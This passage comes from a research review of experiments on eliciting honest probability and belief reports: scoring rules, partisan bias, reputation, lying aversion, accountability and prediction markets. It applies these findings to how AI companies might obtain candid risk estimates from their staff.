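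Danz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate experiment on self-confidence. They asked 142 students in California to compete at adding up numbers and then report the chance that they had come first in a group of four. When students could not see the payment numbers, men put their chances about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. When the numbers were on screen, the gap was 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A payment scheme can therefore hide real disagreement. If an AI company showed its staff a table of payments, a worried safety researcher and a confident product manager might report probabilities that were closer together than their actual beliefs.

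The distortion could matter most for rare dangers from AI. Suppose someone believes that a disaster has a 1% chance. Reporting 11% instead raises their chance of winning the prize from 2% to 21% if the disaster happens, and lowers it from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't. The report is eleven times too high, but their overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point. The experiment had no chances below 20%, so nobody has shown in this setting that people would do this. But the estimated pull was about twice as strong at 20% and 80% as at 30% and 70%, so it may be stronger still for rarer events.

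### Replications and the earlier, better results

These findings have less independent confirmation than the number of follow-ups might suggest. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the bias towards 50% by reanalysing the original data. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but doesn't show whether other people would behave like the Pittsburgh students.

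Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a plan for an October 2025 experiment in which 140 people recruited at a conference would predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, whose odds are known exactly. Only half would see how the binarized rule paid. The final sample was eight people, which is far too few to settle anything, and the registry lists no paper or public data.

Hossain and Okui, who invented the binarized rule, also produced the best-known evidence for it. They had 153 students in Japan report the chance of drawing a ball of a certain colour from an urn whose contents the students knew. After ten practice rounds, each student made one report under the binarized rule and one under the ordinary Brier payment in cash. The average squared error was 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the Brier payment, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

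These squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 10 and 13 percentage points, so the improvement is about 3 points. In the 2010 version of the paper, Hossain and Okui say reports under the binarized rule were 8 points closer to the truth, but they overstate the improvement by taking the square root of the difference between the squared errors. They also excluded 30 of the 306 reports as missing or abnormal, though they say other exclusion rules gave similar results. Reports under the binarized rule still weren't fully honest, since Hossain and Okui could statistically reject the hypothesis that students were simply reporting the true chance.

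Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, ran a similar experiment with 120 students in Melbourne and dropped no data. They compared students who had seen only one of the two rules, so nobody could have guessed the experiment's purpose from reading both sets of instructions. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the average error among risk-averse students was 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the Brier payment. Risk-neutral students did about equally well under both. Both results fit the theory, in which the Brier payment gives risk-averse people a reason to report closer to 50% but gives risk-neutral people no reason to misreport. The theory also predicts that people who enjoy risk will report further from 50%, but only 17 of the students were in that group, too few for a precise test.

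The experiments on the binarized rule conflict less than their conclusions do, because they made different comparisons. Hossain and Okui and the Melbourne team compared one paid rule with another, while in Pittsburgh everyone was under the same rule and only the explanation changed. Leaving aside chances of 50%, the average error in Melbourne works out to about 13 points under the Brier payment and 10 under the binarized rule. In Pittsburgh it was roughly 9 points with full numbers and only 3 or 4 with the bare assurance. These figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because Melbourne used more extreme chances. But they suggest that the Pittsburgh students with full numbers were no less accurate than the Melbourne students whose results had favored the binarized rule, and did badly only compared with students who knew less about the payment.

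Practice probably doesn't explain the difference either. Hossain and Okui's students had ten rounds to learn how the rule worked, but the Pittsburgh students who learned from feedback became less honest over time.

The Brier payment has the same problem as the binarized rule. When Danz and colleagues ran a version of their experiment online with the Brier payment, showing people the numbers raised the share of false reports from 26% to 39% for chances other than 50%. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports.

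### Paying for accuracy or simply asking

None of these experiments shows what people would have reported without a reward for accuracy. Even the Pittsburgh students who received only the assurance could win $8.

Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, made this comparison with online participants who knew the true probabilities. Some reported under the binarized rule, some got no reward for accuracy, and others used a method that can swap a bet on the event for a lottery ticket. Suppose a person reports a 30% chance of an event. The computer draws a random percentage. If it is higher, such as 45%, the person gets a ticket with a 45% chance of the prize. If it is lower, the person keeps the bet and wins the prize if the event happens. Someone who reports too high a number will sometimes keep the bet when the ticket would have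 been better, and someone who reports too low a number will sometimes get the ticket when the bet would have been better.

Both paid methods took more time and effort than simply asking, and both made reports less accurate. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors, while the swapping method reduced accuracy by less. People who were good with probabilities did better than others under the swapping method, but not under the binarized rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on a research blog, adds that people who found the swapping method hard often put in more effort and became more accurate, which didn't happen with the binarized rule.

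*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), an earlier comparison of the same three approaches, found no difference in average accuracy when people knew the probabilities. The evidence that payment makes reports of known probabilities less accurate is therefore mixed, but neither comparison found that payment makes them more accurate.

Reporting a known probability is also close to the best case for unpaid reports, because people don't have to think and have no reason to lie. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, studied a harder task, forming beliefs about a simple two-player game. They compared unpaid reports with five paid methods and again found no difference in accuracy. But the paid reports better predicted people's own subsequent behavior in the game.

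This may be the more interesting result for honesty. Someone who reports 30% and then acts as if the chance were 30% has probably reported a real belief, even if the true figure was 60%. An accuracy test would not detect this. But people who had thought carefully about a paid answer may have then felt they should act on it, so the result is suggestive at best. Danz and colleagues cite other experiments in which paid reports outperformed unpaid ones, so I conclude only that a theoretically correct payment formula does not guarantee that payment will help.

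If the details of a payment rule distort people's reports, researchers can leave them out. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, calls a version of this the "intimidation method", in which researchers tell people that a system rewards truthful answers but don't explain how. In one experiment the review describes, this produced more accurate reports than a proper scoring rule did. The review also warns that the assurance may be untrue for some payment systems, because honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest too.

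Withholding the payment formula would be an odd way to treat the staff of an AI company. Only one of the sixty Pittsburgh students who were given just the assurance asked for the details afterwards, but people who train models for a living would probably ask, or recognise the formula. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on ignorance. They suggest asking coarser questions with larger differences in payment, such as whether a belief is above or below 30%. That could suit a company that only needs to know whether a risk exceeds a threshold, but it would not distinguish a 31% risk from a 90% risk.

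### Party supporters and factual questions

Supporters of the two main American parties often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Two teams of political scientists tested whether small payments would change this. The teams asked for facts instead of probabilities. But people care more about politics than about which urn a computer picked, so these experiments come closer than the urn experiments to a situation where people have a reason to prefer one answer.

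In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber (2015) offered some respondents, chosen at random, a small reward for correct answers. In the first experiment, the reward narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55%. In the second, paying for correct answers narrowed the gap by about 60%, or about 80% when respondents were also paid a smaller amount for "don't know". The larger reduction suggests that many people had been giving their party's answer without much confidence in it.

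Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples about economic conditions. Small payments for accuracy roughly halved the party gap in their answers. An on-screen message asking for accurate answers, without payment, also reduced the gap, so at least some people needed only a reminder that the question was about facts.

The most obvious explanation is that part of the gap came from people favoring their own side, and that payment led them to report what they really thought. But payment may also have made people think harder, in which case their unpaid answers were careless rather than dishonest.

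The paid answers may not have been sincere either. A respondent who believes that the government fakes its unemployment figures can still guess which figure the researchers will mark as correct, and give it to collect the dollar. The gap between the parties' answers then narrows while their beliefs stay just as far apart. Paying people to match an answer key doesn't let researchers distinguish these answers from honest ones.

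Answers about AI risk might follow the same pattern, though none of these experiments tested this. People who worry about AI can give a high probability of catastrophe to show they are serious, and members of a team about to release a model can give a low one to show confidence in their colleagues. If some of these answers are given partly out of loyalty, a small reward for accuracy or a plain request for it might bring them closer to what people believe.

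Finding outcomes to score reports against would be harder for AI than for unemployment, which has official statistics. A company without such outcomes might be tempted to reward agreement with a later internal assessment instead. Staff would then have a reason to predict what management will conclude.

### From an $8 prize to a release decision

In the Pittsburgh experiment, a ten-point misreport cost 8 cents on average. If the prize were $8,000, the same misreport would cost $80, and people might take more care or might be more attracted to the safety of reporting 50%. We can't tell from the experiments with small prizes which would happen.

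Most participants were students or online volunteers, while the people who judge dangerous models are often highly numerate. There is little evidence that numerate people do better under the binarized rule. Skill with probabilities didn't reduce errors in the online comparison, and in Pittsburgh, students who did well on a test of careful reasoning misreported just as often as others, unless they had the calculator. However, scoring well among online participants takes much less skill than a career in machine learning, so people with that background might still do better.

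The most important difference is that employees who supervise AI have an outside stake in what they report. In the urn experiments, nobody acted on the reports, so the students had nothing to gain beyond the prize. Party supporters favoured a side, but a survey answer about unemployment wouldn't cost them a bonus or delay their project. An employee who believes that a model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm might be inclined to raise the number because answering nearer 50% seems safer, and to lower it to protect the value of their shares. If the two pressures roughly cancelled out, the employee would report something close to 10%, and the company couldn't tell that the number was right only by luck.

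## Experiments on reputation, loyalty and the dislike of lying

Most experts never get a prize for accuracy, but they want people to think they know their subject. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, this gives them a reason to hide evidence for an unlikely event. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the theory with 94 people in a laboratory in Milan.

### Experts who want to look well informed

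Half the participants played experts and half played evaluators. In each round, a computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In one urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The expert saw only the shell and told the evaluator "blue" or "orange". The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the urn with matching shells, which would mean that the expert had good information. The expert earned one euro multiplied by that estimate, so an estimate of 60% paid 60 cents.

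To keep things simple, experts who saw a blue shell had to say "blue". Those who saw an orange shell could say "blue" or "orange". Before each draw, the experts chose between reporting honestly and always saying "blue".

In some rounds six in ten cores were blue, and in others eight in ten were. When six in ten are blue, an expert who sees an orange shell can be two-thirds sure that the core is orange. An evaluator who trusts the expert gives a rating of 67% for a correct report and 0% for a wrong one, so the expert gets an average rating of 44% by being honest and 22% by lying. When eight in ten are blue, the core is more likely to be blue even if the shell is orange, by 57% to 43%. The expert then averages 29% by being honest and 38% by lying.

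Evaluators who expect experts to always say "blue" learn nothing from hearing it, so they give a rating of 50% whatever the core turns out to be. Experts then do better by lying than by being honest in both cases, so distrust can produce the dishonesty that evaluators fear.

Once they had some experience of the game, experts chose the honest plan 49% of the time when six cores in ten were blue and 37% of the time when eight were. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but experts often lied even where honesty could have benefited them, partly because they gained so little from it. Given the ratings that evaluators actually gave, honesty earned experts only 2.4 percentage points more than lying with six blue cores, and 10.4 points less with eight.

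The averages also don't show how much the experts differed from one another. About 41% lied most of the time in both cases, and 15% switched between honesty and lying as the theory predicts. Another 30% were mostly honest in both cases, even though honesty cost them money when eight cores were blue.

Meloso and colleagues then replaced the human evaluators with computer programs. When the program accepted every report, the share of honest plans rose to about two-thirds with six blue cores but stayed at about a third with eight. When the program started out neutral and learned from experience, experts behaved much as they had with human evaluators. So most experts were honest only when the evaluator accepted every report and the event was quite uncertain.

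Human evaluators had trouble working out how often experts lied. With eight blue cores, they gave experts whose "blue" report turned out wrong an average rating of 30%, although the experts' behaviour justified about 44%. They seem to have taken inaccuracy as a sign of dishonesty. These low ratings reduced the reward for lying, but not by enough to make honesty the more rewarding choice. Meloso and colleagues suggest that clients could encourage honesty by looking more closely at an expert's record of accuracy.

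That advice depends on the outcome becoming known. If evaluators never saw the core, they could judge experts only by whether their reports sounded typical of a well-informed person. With eight blue cores, a trusting evaluator would rate "blue" at 62% and "orange" at 29%. With six, "blue" would still be rated higher. The experiment always revealed the core, so it didn't test this prediction. But for many questions about dangerous AI models, evaluators never see the outcome. Someone who warns of an unlikely danger would lose standing at once and might never get the chance to be proved right.

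### How much people dislike lying

The experts who stayed honest when lying would have benefited them may have disliked lying. Economists usually study this dislike with a die or a coin. In the die version, participants roll in private, report the number, and receive more money for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but a group that reports far too many sixes almost certainly includes some liars.

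*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Suppose participants roll a die and receive the number they report in dollars. Honest reports would average $3.50, and the average would be $6 if everyone reported a six. At the rate found in the studies, the average would be about $4.10.

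Some people also lie by less than they could, for instance by reporting a five when a six would pay more. This is hard to explain if they feel equally guilty about any lie, since they might as well take the full reward. It makes more sense if they also worry that a six looks suspicious. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond tested many such explanations in new experiments that varied how common high draws were, what participants believed about other people's reports, and whether the experimenter could discover the true draw. The results best fitted an explanation in which people want both to be honest and to look honest.

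In some research, the size of the reward made little difference to how much people lied, although the rewards rarely exceeded about $50. According to *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, dishonesty does depend on the size of the reward. That analysis includes other tasks, such as games in which one person can mislead another, which may be why the conclusions differ. Neither result is strong evidence about how honestly an employee would report if a reassuring answer could raise the value of their shares by $10,000.

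The bigger problem in applying these results to probabilities is that a die shows a definite number, so someone who rolls a two and reports a six knows that this is a lie. A researcher who has read a model's test results might think the chance of serious harm is "maybe 20%, maybe 30%". Writing 15% may not feel like lying, and nobody else will find it suspicious, so the wish to be honest and the wish to look honest both have less effect on the report. The researcher may also settle on a convenient belief before writing anything down, and then even a strong dislike of lying won't help.

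### Taking a side

Experimenters can test for convenient beliefs by assigning people to a side at random and paying them to be accurate. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, did this with 98 business students, who bargained in pairs. One student in each pair represented a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and the other represented the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they failed, a judge who had read the same material set the award.

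Before bargaining, each student guessed what the judge had awarded, and a close guess earned money or marks towards their grade, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. Even so, among pairs who received no further help, the motorcyclist's side guessed $21,783 more on average than the driver's side. Pairs who failed to settle also had guesses that were further apart. Across the whole experiment, their guesses differed by $41,800 on average, compared with $6,562 for pairs who settled.

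Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed this and related experiments and concluded that people evaluate the evidence selectively, partly because people who learned their role only after reading the case were more likely to settle than those who knew it beforehand. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that comparison. Knowing one's role in advance again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical comparison with the original result favoured no effect. They still regard the replication as a success, partly because the effect on settlement seemed to come entirely from how people weighed the legal arguments. I trust the direction of the bias more than its size, and don't expect a bias as large as $21,783 in every setting.

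Some of the pairs in *Creating Convergence* had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The average difference between the two sides' guesses fell to $4,676, and 96% of these pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others. But the instructions also told students that people on their side tended to be too optimistic, so some may have just moved their guesses in the direction the experimenters hinted at. The hint alone seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Babcock and colleagues had earlier found that warning people about the bias did nothing. People who were warned expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

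Listing weaknesses didn't make the two students in a pair agree, either. The published standard errors imply that the difference between their guesses varied by about $29,000 from pair to pair, compared with about $20,000 without the exercise. The students' errors no longer favoured their own side, but they were no smaller.

Auditors are supposed to be neutral, but the companies they audit pay them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large American firm five hypothetical accounting problems. Half the auditors imagined working for the company whose accounts they were reading, and half for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

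This difference is modest, but it came only from a line about who the client was. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed mentioned "auditor independence and bias". But they received no reward for accuracy, so the result can't show whether such a reward would have removed the difference.

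Two further experiments did pay for accuracy, though the participants were mostly students and other young adults instead of auditors. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent advising each of them. The agents first advised their clients on the price. They then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

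In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. In the second, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. The experimenters also asked the agents how far their role had shifted their valuations. The shifts they reported accounted for about an eighth of the difference between the two sides in the first experiment and a third in the second.

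The agents' bets suggest that most of them believed their own valuations. Each agent could double the $3 reward by accepting a stricter test, which required a valuation within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. An agent who had knowingly distorted a valuation would have had little reason to take this bet. In the second experiment 57% took it, although only 25% of the valuations were close enough to win. Still, the agents may have wanted to look consistent with the advice they had just given, and $3 was a small incentive to change their minds.

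The pay scheme made no clear difference to the private valuations. Some agents earned a fixed fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped for more work from the client. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from a biased valuation but were still biased. There were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay scheme, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The bias was about $2 million smaller among agents who never met their clients, but this could have been chance.

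Together, these experiments suggest that paying for accuracy has limited effect. It can bring people's reports closer to their beliefs, but the agents' reports already seem to have been close to their beliefs, and most of the bias was in the beliefs. An AI company that pays staff for accurate risk estimates might therefore get honest reports of beliefs that working on the product has already distorted.

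The reward may also have come too late, because the agents wrote their private valuations after they had spent time advising one side. A company could avoid this by asking its researchers for a probability before they help write the case for release.

### Whether pay weakens the wish to do well

Some psychologists and economists worry that pay can weaken people's existing motives, an effect they call crowding out. A researcher who takes care over a risk estimate because it matters might take less care if the company starts paying a few cents per point of accuracy.

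The best-known evidence comes from *Pay Enough-Or Don't Pay At All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998). Students at the University of Haifa answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a fixed fee. One group received nothing more, while the other three also got 0.1 shekels (about three US cents), 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group with no extra pay averaged about 28 correct answers, and the 0.1-shekel group averaged about 23. The 1-shekel and 3-shekel groups averaged about 35 and 34.

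In a second experiment, 180 school pupils collected charity donations door to door. Pupils who were offered no reward collected about 239 shekels on average, compared with about 154 for those promised 1% of what they collected and about 219 for those promised 10%. Both rewards reduced donations, but the larger one reduced them less.

Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe one explanation, that people treat the pay as information about what the task is for. A student paid only the fixed fee may feel that it already covers doing the test properly. A tiny payment per answer suggests that each answer is worth almost nothing, so the student tries less hard.

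Crowding out is less general than the paper's title implies. Differences between students were often much larger than differences between pay levels. As the blog Decision Science News points out, the best and worst students in each of the two better-paid groups were 34 correct answers apart. Huffman found that a minority of workers said performance pay added to their motivation. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) tested whether crowding out is more likely among people who already care about the task. If it is, many people who work on AI safety would be more prone to it.

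A related claim is that a small cash payment makes people less willing to help than no payment, because it turns a favour into a transaction. Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments behind this claim in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help* and found that larger rewards made people more willing to help, especially when the rewards were in cash.

None of these studies measured honesty. Solving IQ problems and knocking on doors take effort, while reporting a belief one already holds takes almost none. The closest evidence is the online comparison in which paying participants to report known probabilities made their reports less accurate. But participants spent more time and effort when paid, so confusion about the payment rule explains the result better than a loss of motivation. The risk of crowding out seems a reason to avoid token bonuses for accuracy, but not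 to expect a fixed fee, like the one the AI forecasting panel pays its experts, to make anyone less honest.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

A company can also hold people accountable, meaning that they expect to have to explain or defend their judgements to someone. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates. But in a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability leads to more careful and self-critical thinking mainly when people know about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves to an opinion tend to look for ways to defend it.

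Lerner and Tetlock also favoured holding people accountable for how they reached a judgement rather than for how it turned out. The usual argument is that pressure for results makes people anxious and defensive, while having to explain their reasoning makes them think. But most of the supporting experiments lasted a single session and used tasks where the experimenters already knew the right answer.

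Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared three kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. It had 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. The researchers gave all the forecasters in the main comparison the same training, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both equally.

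Forecasters who were held accountable for their accuracy received Brier scores as the questions resolved. Those held accountable for their reasoning received a monthly score out of 100. Half was based on other forecasters' ratings of how useful their written explanations were and how well they applied the training. The other half was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, although the forecasters didn't know exactly which habits counted.

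The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used earlier in this report. Lower scores are better. The average scored 0.277 for forecasters accountable for their accuracy, 0.330 for those accountable only for their reasoning, and 0.297 for those accountable for both. The usual advice therefore failed here, and the gap grew over time.

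A separate comparison found a larger difference. Forecasters who were held accountable for their accuracy scored 0.282, while others who received no feedback and weren't held accountable for anything scored 0.411. This evidence is weaker because the second group also had no training, and Chang and colleagues say the groups were not well matched. Training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for their accuracy did about as well as trained ones.

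Asking for reasons may still be a good idea. The experiment tested only one version of the method, and forecasters could improve their scores by writing more comments whether or not their forecasts got better. The accuracy group also received more useful feedback, because the reasoning group didn't see a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The reasoning group's explanations helped other people more, and forecasters who read them and then revised their own forecasts became more accurate.

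That benefit may matter more for AI than it did in the tournament, because a company deciding whether to release a model has no outcomes against which to judge its staff's probability reports. A written explanation at least lets an outside evaluator check the evidence and notice what is missing. Under Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, requiring explanations would work best if the staff knew about the requirement from the start and couldn't guess which answer the reader preferred. The second condition is hard to meet when the reader is a manager who wants to release the model.

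The forecasters also had no outside stake in the answers, and the researchers measured their accuracy but not their honesty. Welton Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found across several studies that accountability generally didn't improve judgements on politically charged questions or on questions where chance played a large part, and sometimes made them worse. Many questions about the risks of AI are both politically charged and strongly affected by chance.

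## Play-money and real-money prediction markets compared

Traders in a prediction market express their beliefs indirectly, through the contracts they buy and sell. Some markets use real money, and others use play money that traders can't cash in. If people need a financial reward to reveal what they believe, prices on real-money markets should be more accurate. Comparisons so far have found small differences or none, though few tested questions where traders had much reason to mislead anyone.

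### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if a company releases a model by June. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 10 cents per contract. The trader's buying pushes the price up until it reaches 60 cents, where there is no more expected profit. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi give a similar example in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* and note that it assumes a trader who doesn't mind risk, has enough money and sees no better bargain elsewhere.

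Some markets, including the one that Strijbis and colleagues ran, use an automated trader that always offers a price. Its formula builds on the logarithmic scoring rule, and in effect it pays each trader for improving on the last trader's report. In one version, a trader who moves the price from *q* to *r* gains $100 × ln(*r*/*q*) if the event happens and $100 × ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)] if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. Moving the price from 50% to 60% earns $18.23 if the event happens and loses $22.31 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects to make about $2 from that trade, more than from stopping at any other price.

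This gives traders a reason to act on what they know, but it doesn't make them honest. A trader who believes 90% when the price is 60% may buy slowly over several days to avoid alerting others, and the price stays too low in the meantime. Another may buy openly, wait for others to follow, and sell to them at a profit. A trader with an outside stake may accept a loss to change what observers believe. With the formula above, lowering a correct price from 20% to 10% costs the trader $4.44 on average. Other traders can then profit by pushing the price back up, but only if they notice the change and know the new price is wrong.

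The market price can differ from traders' average belief even if every trader acts on an honest belief. The economist Charles Manski made this point in 2006, as noted in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026). For example, ten traders might each have $100 and bet it all on whichever side looks profitable. Six think an event has a 65% chance, and four think it has a 5% chance. At a price of 60 cents, the six spend $600 on 1,000 contracts that pay if the event happens, and the four spend $400 on 1,000 contracts that pay if it doesn't. The market balances at 60%, although the average belief is 41%.

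### Football, politics and the World Cup

The best-known comparison, *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), covers 208 American football games in 2003. It uses the last price before noon on the day of each game at TradeSports, where people bet real money, and at NewsFutures, where they used play money. Favourites at TradeSports had an average price of 65.1% and won 65.9% of the time. At NewsFutures the figures were 65.6% and 66.8%.

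The average gap between price and outcome was 43.9 percentage points at TradeSports, which used real money, and 43.6 at NewsFutures, which used play money. The published errors imply Brier scores of about 0.219 and 0.218, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. To test the difference, the researchers randomly swapped the two markets' prices 10,000 times. The real difference in average error was larger than the shuffled one 62% of the time, far short of the usual 95% standard. They also entered both markets' prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. The play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th after fourteen weeks, and they finished the season sixth and eighth, respectively.

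However, neither market could have beaten the other by much, because their prices for the same game differed by only 3.4 points on average. As Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge, traders on both sites could read the same sports pages and bookmakers' odds, and they had little reason to hide their opinions about football. The sites also had different members, and the richest NewsFutures players could use their play money to bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Servan-Schreiber was the chief executive of NewsFutures, which sold prediction-market software, although anyone could check the prices against the results.

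Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared the same two sites on a wider range of events, including golf tournaments, movements in financial markets and whether John Edwards would become the Democratic candidate for vice president. According to Luckner (2008), in *Predictive Power of Markets*, they again found no significant difference for team sports. On the other events, the real-money prices were slightly but significantly more accurate, even though an average of only 201 contracts changed hands at TradeSports, the real-money site, compared with 7,600 at NewsFutures. Rosenbloom and Notz speculated that traders in team sports took cues from outside sources such as betting odds, which would help a play-money market match the accuracy of a real-money one.

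*Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) reduced the differences between sites by comparing both kinds of contract on a single site, iPredict. Across all 44,169 trades, play-money prices were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among contracts on the same events, real-money prices were significantly more accurate. The second result deserves more weight, because the first could arise from people using play money on easier questions. The number of trades makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since hundreds of trades may concern one event. Trading volume was also related to accuracy, so the difference may partly reflect how much people traded rather than the type of money they used.

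Luckner's own experiment, in Karlsruhe, randomly assigned sixty students to three separate groups of twenty, which traded play money on the last twenty matches of the 2006 football World Cup. Each student in the first group received €50 however they traded. In the second group, the three richest traders won €500, €300 and €200, and the rest got nothing. Students in the third group received payments proportional to their final play-money wealth, averaging €50.

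| How the group earned its pay | Matches where the highest-priced outcome happened | Average price of the outcome that happened | Sum of the three prices for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed €50 | 7 of 20 | 41 | 98 |
| Prizes for the top three | 9 of 20 | 52 | 103 |
| In proportion to wealth | 4 of 20 | 27 | 53 |

Each match had three possible outcomes, and the prices of the three should have added up to about 100. Luckner thinks the students whose pay depended on their wealth were afraid of losing it. About three-quarters of the students who took a separate lottery test were risk-averse. Buyers offered too little, and sellers who had to meet a weekly trading minimum accepted the low offers. The prize money seems to have overcome this caution, even though in theory contests with a few winners encourage people to exaggerate.

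The experiment was small. Luckner reports a statistically significant difference between nine correct matches and four, but a standard two-sided test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.09. The average prices of the actual outcomes did not differ significantly, and in four matches the students on fixed pay made no trades. Luckner also warns against applying the result to public real-money markets, which probably attract people who enjoy risk. An AI company that ran a market among its staff would be closer to the experiment, because it would have to include cautious people.

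### Newer markets and the 2024 election

The real-money markets are now much larger. The best known are Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States. In July 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) compared them with Hypermind, a play-money market. The report appeared on Hypermind's own website, so the company was assessing itself.

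Halfway through each market's life, Hypermind's prices had an average Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi. Hypermind has few sports markets, which were the hardest to predict on the other two platforms. After adjusting for this, the scores for Polymarket and Kalshi were 0.155 and 0.151. But Hypermind's score covers 1,141 markets since 2014, while the others cover 259 and 183 markets that an independent website picked because other platforms had markets on similar events. These events were mostly different from Hypermind's and may have been harder to predict. Servan-Schreiber therefore concludes only that the three are in the same range.

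The calibration errors were also similar, at 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. However, 88% of the Kalshi markets had prices between 45% and 50%. These were mostly short-term contracts close to coin tosses, for which good calibration takes little skill.

Traders on Manifold, another play-money site, also forecast ordinary questions well. Their winnings have no cash value, though traders can donate them to charity (*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, 2026). Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Crowds Believe in You* that the final prices of Manifold markets on outside events were off by only 0.9 points on average. They didn't compare these prices with Polymarket's for the same events, so the finding is weak evidence on whether real money would have improved accuracy.

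Just before the 2024 American presidential election, Polymarket and other real-money markets gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance, while Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus gave him about 50%. Trump's win was only weak evidence for the higher figure, as Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* explains, though many people credited the money. A win is only 1.2 times as likely if the true chance is 60% as if it is 50%, so someone who thought the two figures equally plausible before the election should afterwards give 60% a probability of about 55%. If 60% really was right each time, it would take roughly 150 independent elections like this to become 95% sure that it was right rather than 50%.

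The same problem affects Crane and Strumpf's more detailed study, which used data that Kalshi supplied. In the national race, the daily prices on Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three forecasting models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But a forecaster who said "59% Trump" every day would have scored 0.168, so the markets' scores mainly reflect that they leaned towards the winner. Kalshi's prices also beat the polling models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, and polling errors tend to recur across states. In 24 races for the House of Representatives with very little trading, a polling model did better than Kalshi's prices.

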